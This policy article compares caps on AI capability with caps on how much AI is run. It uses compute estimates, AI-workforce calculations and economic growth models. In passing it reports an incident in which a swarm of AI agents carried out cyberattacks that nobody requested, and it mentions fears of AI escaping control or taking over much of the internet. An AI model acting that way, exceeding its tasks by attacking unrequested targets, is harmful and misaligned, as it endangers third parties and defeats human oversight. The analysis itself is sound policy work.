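# Limiting how much AI is run as well as how capable it is

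## How does limiting the amount of AI differ from limiting its ability?

Most proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI), or to keep it under human control, limit how able an AI system may become or how fast its developers may improve it. A smaller set limits how much AI anyone may run, by capping the number of copies at work, the computing power behind them, or the share of human work that people hand over to them. The distinction matters because a developer that has built one AI system can run many copies of it. A law that capped every system's ability at the level of a skilled professional would not determine whether one company may run a thousand of them or a hundred million.

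### Models, instances and compute

The debate mostly concerns large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These programs take in and produce text, and with suitable tools they also write software, search the web and operate other programs. At the core of each model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this simple procedure as the main source of a model's intelligence. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques developers use mostly make use of what pretraining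 has already produced.

Inference means running a trained model to do work. The model's weights normally stay fixed during inference. Chips combine them with the user's text through many multiplications and additions, producing the answer one fragment at a time. Each running copy of the model is called an instance, and a data centre can run many instances of one model at once, each on a different task.

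Both training and inference use compute, the general word for computing power devoted to AI. Analysts usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), and a data centre by its operations per second or its number of chips. A company that finishes training a model can often use many of the same chips to run it.

Training a leading model is very expensive, but the product is a computer file. A hospital that needs a second surgeon has to find another person who has spent a decade or more learning the job. A developer that needs a second instance of a model loads the same file onto more chips, paying only for the chips and electricity that instance uses. The supply of compute therefore limits how many instances can run.

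Every copy of a model starts from the same weights, so a flaw in one is likely to be a flaw in all of them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that a small misalignment (a mismatch between what a system does and what its makers intended) in ChatGPT could do a great deal of harm when multiplied across hundreds of millions of users. In that example, the harm grows with use while the model's ability stays the same.

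### Caps on ability, caps on scale and limits on delegation

A capability cap limits how able an AI system may be, for example to no better than the best human experts. A scale cap limits how much AI is run, whether regulators count it in instances, inference compute, chips or robots. A delegation limit restricts the share or kind of work that people may hand over to AI.

Suppose a town council worries that one employment agency is gaining too much influence. The council could limit how skilled the agency's workers are, which is like a capability cap on AI. It could limit how many people the agency hires, which is like a scale cap. Or it could limit which jobs the workers hold, allowing them to keep accounts and drive buses but not to serve as judges or police officers, which is like a delegation limit.

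Each rule leaves a gap on its own. If the council limited only skill, the agency could still fill every office in town with competent people. If it limited only headcount, a few exceptional recruits might outmanoeuvre everyone else. A rule on jobs would keep the agency's workers out of the courts and the police, but the agency could still employ every accountant in the region.

The ability of an AI system is hard to separate from the number of instances running. A thousand instances may solve a problem that one can't, if each tries a different approach and a checking program keeps whichever answer works. Anyone writing a capability cap therefore has to specify whether it applies to one instance or a team, and how much compute testers may spend on each task. Testing one instance for an hour could miss what many instances of the same model can do in a month.

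Policy can also limit the speed of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of ability is developed within a jurisdiction. This ties the limit to a date. A capability cap that rises on a schedule has much the same effect, and many current proposals combine the two.

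### Rapid shifts of power

Apart from accidents, the main reason to care about how much AI is run is that it could affect the balance of power. A power shift is rapid when the relative economic, military or political strength of countries, companies or groups changes faster than rivals and institutions can respond.

Strength in this definition is relative, so if every country doubled its industrial output in the same year, none would have gained on the others. The speed of a change also matters only relative to how fast others can respond. When a company takes twenty years to dominate a market, competitors have time to copy its methods, and courts and legislatures have time to act. If it took six months, most of those responses would come too late. The definition covers any winner, including a democracy, a dictatorship or a private firm.

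Several leaders of AI companies already accept parts of this concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared political institutions facing AI to a wise but ponderous tree that needs a full day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he noted that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI has said it does not want power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". The concerns about slow institutions and concentrated power don't depend on AI surpassing human experts. Suddenly adding a very large number of merely competent AI workers to one side might be enough, but whether it would be is a separate question of numbers, bottlenecks and rivals.

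### What the leading proposals would limit

Two of the most prominent proposals came out on the same day, 30 November 2026. Both concern how able AI becomes and how quickly.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers must show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman want these limits because a system vastly beyond human understanding might escape human control even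 if its developers had aligned it perfectly.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N fragments, the calculation takes the probability p that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one quarter would score 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Faisal reported that Pachocki himself concedes that developers cannot easily compare the score across companies, and that it does not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step before answering.

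A limit on perplexity does not limit quantity, because perplexity is a property of the weights, and ten million instances of a model have the same score as one. A company that stopped at an agreed threshold could keep adding instances for as long as it could get chips, and neither of the two principles would prevent this. The plan might limit numbers indirectly, because OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a staff that can monitor a thousand instances may not be able to monitor a million. But that would depend on how the test was worded. As Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

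Amodei's plan is more detailed and relies on law. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm with greater capabilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. A swarm is dangerous partly because of its size, but Amodei worried about the ability of the models in it and proposed slowing the growth of that ability.

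*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the pacing of frontier AI in general. It rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it, and a qualified agency could lengthen this wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

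These measures would probably delay very capable AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the delay with a forecasting model, generously assuming that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates delays of about two and four weeks respectively for a 14-day wait kept up throughout. The six-week delay to pretraining would add only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they cover only when a given ability arrives, not how many instances a company runs afterwards.

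Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model for AI research. During the wait, the company could still run any number of instances for customers or for its own business, unless another rule blocked the model. It could use older models for AI research throughout, and after the wait it could run as many instances of the new model on that research as its chips allowed. The plan would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but this power would apply to each model separately. Once the government had cleared a model, the five principles would not limit the number of instances.

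Amodei did consider a narrower limit on quantity. In September, he floated two options: capping the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, or blocking models that cross an ability threshold without matching safety measures. By November he preferred the thresholds because he thought they reward companies for making models safer. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while thresholds would not. Even the cap on research compute was meant only to slow the growth of ability, and companies could have moved the chips to inference.

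Limiting AI's ability can increase the amount of AI in use, as two options from a menu published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026 show. The simplest option on the menu is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Ability would stop rising, while the amount of AI in use would rise to whatever the chips could support. A milder option would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it must publish, leaving about 5% for everything else. Both rules slow development by directing chips towards use. A scale cap would restrict that use, so a government that adopted both kinds of limit would have to decide what else the chips should do.

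There are sensible reasons to focus on limiting ability. Human experts can often check the work of a system at their own level, but they may be unable to check one far above it. Societies also do not normally limit the number of skilled workers, since more doctors and engineers make most people better off. Altman expects the 2030s to bring "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy, and regards them as the basis for almost every other kind of progress. Much of that abundance would come from running AI in very large numbers, which a scale cap would restrict. But checking takes time, and people who could review the work of a hundred expert-level instances could not review that of a hundred million. Ordinary labour markets also have no precedent for a single employer that can copy its best worker at will.

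If governments held AI at the level of the best human experts, would they still need to limit how much of it people run, and could such a limit work?

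## Why could power shift quickly even if no AI surpassed human experts?

A country's output depends partly on how many people work there, and human workforces grow slowly. The world's population grows by less than 1% a year, and a child born today will not start working for about two decades. An AI workforce grows whenever its owner installs more chips or finds a way to run the same model with fewer operations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on automated AI research, describes such efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor" because the same chips can run more instances, even if no instance becomes more capable.

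In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described a scenario with an agreed pause at the level of top human experts. The number of expert-level AIs would still double once or twice a year, and annual economic growth would reach about 85%. At that doubling rate, the AI workforce would grow tenfold in 20 to 40 months. A human population growing at 1% a year would need more than two centuries to do the same.

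The extra AI workers also produce income that can buy chips to run still more of them, and this cycle can continue as long as chip factories and power stations can expand. If only one country or company had such a cycle, it could pull away from its rivals even if none of its AIs were better than a good human professional.

### What ten times the workforce would do to output

Economists often summarise production with a formula in which output depends on labour and on capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. A common version is:

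output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

With these exponents, 1% more labour raises output by about two thirds of 1%. Suppose capital stays fixed and AI instances able to do any job increase the workforce tenfold. Output then rises to 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times its old level. The increase is less than tenfold because ten times as many workers share the same equipment.

Now suppose AI can do only half of the tasks, perhaps the paperwork but not the plumbing, while the same number of people as before do the rest. If the two halves count equally, total labour becomes:

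labour = (labour on AI's half)^(1/2) × (labour on the human half)^(1/2)

If labour on AI's half increases tenfold, total labour rises by a factor of about 3.2, and output by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If everyone whom AI replaced also moved to the human half and doubled the labour there, output would reach about 2.7 times its old level.

Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year and only one gains the AI workforce. If AI can do every task, that country's output rises to 464 and its share of their combined output from 50% to 82%. If AI can do half the tasks, its output rises to 215 and its share to 68%. The other country still produces 100 units, but its economy is now much smaller than its rival's.

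Investment could then widen the gap. Suppose the first country has capital worth 300 units and always invests a fifth of its output. It used to invest 20 units a year, much of which replaced worn-out equipment. With an output of 464, it would invest 93 units in a single year, almost a third of its original capital stock.

### How GATE separates the tasks AI can do from the number of workers doing them

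The research group Epoch AI built a full model of the economy around the same step, called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), its researchers treat automation as two separate quantities. One is the share of tasks that AI can do, which rises mainly with the compute that developers spend on training. The other is the number of "digital workers" on each of those tasks, which rises with the compute available for inference. For any task that AI can do,

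digital workers = inference compute given to the task ÷ compute needed to match one human worker

GATE adds these digital workers to the people doing the same task. On all other tasks only people count. It then combines the tasks into one figure for total labour:

total labour = (average over all tasks of labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how far plentiful labour on one task can make up for scarce labour on another. A value of zero gives the half-and-half formula above. GATE uses negative values, with a default of −0.65, so tasks that humans still do hold back the rest more strongly. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

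Putting −0.65 into the worked example, with capital and human labour fixed, gives the following multiples of the original output.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ten times the labour on those tasks | Unlimited labour on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| 100% | 4.6 | no ceiling |

Adding digital workers does little if AI can perform only a minority of tasks. If AI can do 50% of tasks, even an infinite supply of digital workers would only double output, but at 90% their number matters a great deal. A capability cap would limit the share of tasks AI can do but not the number of digital workers, so its effect on output depends on how high it is set. A cap at the level of top human experts would still let AI do most desk work, but not manual work unless robots also improved.

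Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that, in American data, the productivity of machines on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They concluded that the main benefit of automation came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

GATE is well suited to studying the effect of how much AI is run because it leaves out most of what a superhuman AI might contribute. It holds technology outside AI constant, so its AI systems never invent a better turbine or drug. Full automation in the model means only that AI matches people on every task. Epoch AI's documentation describes a massive increase in the labour force as the main way growth could accelerate.

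Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reported growth of 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3% a year while automation is under way. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) found that growth could pass 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it could do somewhere between 50% and 70%. These rates are much higher than the table would suggest, because in GATE the share of tasks that AI can do keeps rising, displaced workers move to other jobs, and investment adds capital every year.

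GATE's default settings produced economic growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely, and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025 alone. They therefore added three obstacles: companies that capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who never change tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

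Two of GATE's remaining assumptions favour fast growth. AI can replace people on every task without robots or other new equipment, and the model leaves out the time businesses take to adopt a technology. Its assumption that technology stays constant favours slower growth. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions, but they show that a growing number of digital workers could produce very fast growth under standard economic assumptions if AI can do a large and rising share of the work.

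### The case for single-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an adapted textbook growth model can produce explosive economic growth, because machines that replace labour remove the shortage of workers that normally slows growth. They also think AI's capabilities are already exploding. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

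They advise asking how much richer a country will plausibly be, then working out the growth rate from that. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7% a year, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. In their worked example, a 4.6-fold rise in output over 15 years amounts to almost 11% a year, which is above their line, and a 2.2-fold rise amounts to just over 5%, which is below it. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do nearly all tasks in that time or only about half.

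Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what AI produces. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to make it. AI-enabled cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. And AI has to speed up technological progress by automating research. GATE produces double-digit growth without the last condition, so that condition may not be necessary, but GATE assumes most of the others.

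Their condition on spending is about bottlenecks. Some jobs are too messy to automate fully, some services are valuable because a person provides them, and some physical inputs are scarce. As AI makes other things cheap, households spend more of their income on what stays expensive, such as housing and care, and these limit how fast the whole economy grows. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%, spread over decades. In the worked example, AI replaced a third of the inputs and output more than doubled. The results probably differ because Jones assumes that the remaining human work holds back the rest of the economy more strongly.

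Adoption may also be slow. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the American economy's main source of power until 1920. Factory owners had to replace machines and rearrange buildings before they could benefit. Offices can use AI through computers they already own, so it may spread faster, but firms still have to redesign jobs, check quality and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

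Moll and Imas also argue that adding AI to the economy is different from adding a million workers. A million people could drive, cook and build as well as write, and they would spend their wages. AI instances buy nothing for themselves, so demand for what they produce must come from their owners, their customers or the government. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle similarly complains that most economic studies of AI examine how much productivity will rise but seldom what people will want the extra output for.

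GDP growth may understate the change. It is roughly the sum of the growth of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. If people spend 2% of their money on software and the quantity of software grows by 50%, this adds one percentage point to GDP growth. If software becomes so cheap that its share falls to 1%, the same 50% adds only half a point. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* presents this as one reason, though not a very strong one, why GDP might grow slowly even under full automation.

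The evidence does not yet settle the dispute. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15% only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The forecasts in *Forecasts of AI growth extended (2025)*, a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham, range from an extra 0.1 points of growth a year to growth of about 30% a year.

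People who have studied the question together have not agreed either. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median estimate was 5% among the forecasters and 25% among the experts. After the two groups read each other's arguments, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' did not change. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the opposing case and still did not converge.

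In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth (2026)*, Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% within any single year through the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is one in five, so someone could take MacAskill's side while believing that slower growth was much more likely.

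### How much a scale cap would then prevent

If Moll and Imas are right, a scale cap has less to prevent. If one of the two equal countries in the earlier example grew at 4.7% a year for 15 years because of AI while the other grew at 2%, the faster one would end up with about 60% of their combined output. At 10% a year it would have about 76%. A move from 50% to 60% over 15 years would be large but not rapid, since rivals and legislatures would have time to respond. The cap would also give up part of the gain from AI. In RAND simulations, fully autonomous systems added an average of 3.8 percentage points more growth a year than assistive ones.

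One part of the economy could still change quickly while the whole grows slowly. Moll and Imas are cautious mostly because growth across the whole economy requires thousands of industries to adopt AI and households to buy what it makes. A government that wants more intelligence analysts or a company that wants more software does not have to wait for hospitals and builders to adopt AI.

### Power that GDP does not measure

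Most countries spend a few percent of GDP on their armed forces, and less on police and intelligence, so a large change in what these organisations can do may barely affect national output. Statisticians also usually value government services at what they cost to provide, because these services aren't sold in a market. If a security agency replaced expensive analysts with cheap AI instances, its measured contribution to GDP could fall even if it did ten times as much work.

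A government could gain power by running many AI instances of ordinary ability, for example to monitor its population. Spending half an hour a week reading the messages of each of 50 million adults would take 625,000 full-time staff working 40 hours a week. Few governments could recruit that many people, pay them and keep the programme secret, and some of the recruits would refuse or talk to journalists. AI instances that read as well as a competent clerk could do the same work, and the government would need only the chips to run them and access to the messages.

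Hacking also depends partly on labour, since attackers search large amounts of code for mistakes and try many targets. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident that Amodei cited, a swarm of agents carried out attacks that nobody had requested. A state that could assign a hundred thousand competent AI hackers to a rival's power grid might gain an advantage long before any effect appeared in growth figures. But defenders can use AI to find and repair the same mistakes, so the advantage depends on who runs more instances and who starts first.

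Kokotajlo also worries about domestic politics. He argued that a president could not use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, because they are of little use in domestic struggles, whereas superintelligence would be useful in all of them. His argument concerns AI far beyond human ability, but part of it may also apply to human-level systems, because rulers have always depended on officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A ruler with enough AI staff would depend on fewer of them. In Kokotajlo's scenario, large companies do not use their "armies of AIs" to manipulate elections during the pause, partly because several companies in several countries have equally capable systems and the public can see how they were trained.

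The advantage of running more AI instances has limits here too. Extra analysts and planners would not give a country more shells or ships, and nuclear weapons would still deter an attack however many instances a rival ran. Extra analysts also become less useful once the others have read everything worth reading. The danger from numbers alone is therefore greatest in work that is mostly reading, writing and code, where people now have to do the work themselves and one side can run far more instances than anyone else.

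## How many AI workers does a given amount of compute support?

How much one side gains from having many AI workers depends on how much work its chips can do. The effective AI workforce is the number of human workers whose output the running AI instances could match. Four quantities determine its size, and analysts know some of them much better than others.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word. If matching one worker takes a certain number of tokens per second, then:

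effective AI workforce = chips × share of time in use × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second that one worker's output requires

A company with 1,000 chips that are busy half the time and each generate 600 tokens a second when busy produces 300,000 tokens a second on average. If AI needs 30 tokens a second to do one person's work, those chips support 10,000 AI workers. Like GATE's digital workers, these AI workers count as workers only for tasks that AI can already do.

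### The calculation for OpenAI

Companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research, which leaves about 870,000 for inference.

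Those chips are not always busy, because demand rises and falls during the day. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a commercial service uses its chips 50% of the time, leaving spare capacity for peaks.

The number of tokens per second depends on the model, the chip and the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates it for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion weights are publicly available, running on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The chips first process the user's text and store notes on it in memory. Then they write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they must read the model's weights (about 500 gigabytes) and the stored notes. One reading of the weights can serve hundreds of users at once, but each user has separate notes, which grow with the length of the text. A rack's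 output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, and at about 130 when each has 25,000.

After correcting this calculation against real tests, Epoch AI estimated that the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could write 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for requests typical of coding agents, and 500 million for very long ones. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 8 million H100-equivalents, so the estimates come to about 2,500, 750 and 60 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. The figure of 750 suits office work that involves reading a lot of background material.

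The number of tokens needed to match a worker is the hardest quantity to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* does so in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks from the evaluation group METR that take a person about an hour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on each, or between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day of such tasks. The geometric mean of that range is about 2.5 million tokens, which is 29 tokens a second over 24 hours.

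Putting the numbers together:

870,000 × 0.5 × 750 ÷ 29 ≈ 11 million workers

For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. Epoch AI's own median estimate for OpenAI was 7 million AI workers, when the company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. Scaling that estimate to 870,000 H100-equivalents gives almost 13 million. The two results are close partly because both use METR's tasks to estimate how many tokens a worker needs.

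### How far the answer moves

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others as they are, gives very different results.

| Input | Range | Effective AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for inference | 630,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 8 to 14 million |
| Share of time in use | 25% to 90% | 6 to 20 million |
| Tokens per second per H100-equivalent | 60 to 2,500 | 0.9 to 38 million |
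| Tokens per worker per day | 8 million down to 240,000 | 3.5 to 117 million |

The range for chips comes from Epoch AI's 90% interval, and the range for time in use is only an illustration. OpenAI could support about 100,000 AI workers if every input were at its worst, and almost 900 million if every input were at its best. Neither extreme is likely, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of workers ran from 400,000 to about 300 million.

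Most of the uncertainty about the number of AI workers comes from how much text a job involves and how many tokens the model needs to do it. The number of chips, which a government could find out most easily, is among the smaller sources of uncertainty. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as a poorly measured variable. It also varies between tasks, since GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take up. Epoch AI thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a chip running a leading model would probably generate fewer tokens than one running Kimi K2.6, though each token might be more useful.

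Estimates for the whole world differ even more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips working at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6 under the assumptions above, they would support between 155 and 207 million workers, compared with roughly 3.5 billion working people. But many of these chips do other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see online. 01.me arrived at only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumed about as many tokens per worker as the OpenAI calculation, but one of its methods divides the AI providers' revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of the tokens one worker needs. That counts the work customers already pay for, which is much less than all the chips could do.

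At the other extreme, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. This was an upper bound that assumed the agents would run on cheap models.

Some older estimates compared chips with the human brain instead of counting tokens. OpenAI's inference chips could do about 10^25 operations a day. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, those chips could support only about 100,000 workers, one seventieth of Epoch AI's median estimate. But nobody knows how many operations a brain does, and a model need not work like a brain to do the same job.

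### What a legal limit could count

An instance has no fixed output, which is a problem for a scale cap that counts instances the way people count workers. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that chips produce the most tokens in total when they serve many users at once, so a company can give each user faster answers by accepting less total output. Many commercial services generate about 35 tokens a second for each user, while SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 on a single server with eight Blackwell chips. If 29 tokens a second counts as one worker, an instance running all day would match about one person at the slower speed and about 17 at the faster one.

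It is also unclear what counts as one instance. A rack that holds one copy of Kimi K2.6 may serve hundreds of users, and a lawyer could call that one instance or several hundred. An agent can also start sub-agents, each a further instance that takes on part of its task. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) wrote in *AgentX* that long agent tasks with many steps now dominate commercial inference, and they included sub-agents in their test of chips for this work. If the law counted an agent and its sub-agents as one instance, a company could run a whole department under a single permit. If it counted every sub-agent, the total would change from minute to minute as agents started and stopped them.

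Tokens are a better unit than instances. AI companies already count them to charge customers, and a fast instance uses up its allowance sooner than a slow one. But a token from a small model is usually worth less than one from a large model, and developers choose how their models divide text into tokens. If a company made its model's tokens twice as long, the model could write the same report with half as many.

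A limit would also have to specify whether it covers the text a model reads or only the text it writes. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, but by Epoch AI's rough calculation only about 130 million of those were output.

Compute has the advantage of depending on physical chips, although checking what the chips are doing is harder. Its weakness as a measure is that H100-equivalents count a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, while the speed of writing long answers depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that gap continued for three years, the growth factor for agent work would be more than five times the one for arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*,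 therefore counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. A regulator could adopt a similar index, but would have to update it as chip designs changed.

### Why a fixed cap on compute does not fix the workforce

A larger problem than measuring compute is that developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer operations, for example by training a smaller model to match a larger one or by getting an answer in fewer steps. The effective AI workforce is the amount of compute multiplied by the number of workers each unit supports. If the number of workers per unit triples every year, a fixed stock of chips supports 27 times as many workers after three years, which would turn OpenAI's 11 million into about 300 million.

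To hold the workforce steady, the government would have to divide the cap by three every year. After three years, the company could use less than 4% of the compute it started with. If its compute instead grew fourfold each year, about as fast as OpenAI's grew in both 2024 and 2025, the workforce would grow 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year.

| Years after the start | Workforce if compute stays fixed | Compute that keeps the workforce steady | Workforce if compute grows fourfold a year |
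|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 11% | 144 |
| 3 | 27 | 4% | 1,728 |

Growth at this rate soon makes the starting number less important. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, predicted that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. With the efficiency assumed for OpenAI, that stock would support about 1.3 billion workers if it were used only for inference. If efficiency then tripled each year, the same stock would support almost 12 billion after two years, more than the world's population. A tenfold error in the starting number would shift the date at which the number of workers reached a given level by about two years if compute stayed fixed, and by less than one year if compute grew fourfold a year.

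A cap on tokens would not have to fall as fast, because generating each token with fewer operations does not raise the number of tokens allowed. But it would still have to fall as models learned to finish tasks in fewer tokens.

The efficiency figure is uncertain, and mistakes compound. If a regulator cut the compute cap by two thirds a year, expecting efficiency to triple annually, and it grew fivefold instead, the workforce would be 4.6 times the intended size after three years. Companies also know more about their efficiency than the regulator does, and they have a commercial reason to understate it. A capability cap might make this worse, because a company that may not build a more capable model has good reason to move its researchers to making the permitted one run on less compute.

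The gains from using fewer bits for each number may run out. Chips can do roughly twice as many operations when each number takes up half as many bits, and developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds little or no room to go lower.

### How fast efficiency is growing

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Stewart said this was faster than for any other transformative technology in history. If efficiency gains accounted for the whole fall, a cap on compute would have to shrink by 92% a year to hold the AI workforce steady.

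But the figure measures what customers pay for a given test score, which can fall for reasons other than efficiency. Chips do about 30% more computation per dollar each year, which makes answers cheaper without reducing the compute they use. Competition can also lower prices by reducing profit margins. A cheap new model may match an old one on the benchmark because its developer trained it on similar questions, but do worse at ordinary work. In a debate over *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, one participant accepted that the cost of reaching benchmark scores had fallen 16- to 26-fold a year but thought this overstated the progress in algorithms.

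How fast the price falls also depends on which score analysts choose. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. For other milestones, Epoch AI has found yearly falls ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate efficiency gains from other causes of falling prices. It considers only models with public weights, because many companies can host these and competition keeps their prices close to cost. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, it finds an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, the rate in the table above. This rate is a better guide for a cap on compute than the 13-fold figure, but it still relies on benchmarks to judge whether two models are equally good.

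### Trading numbers for quality

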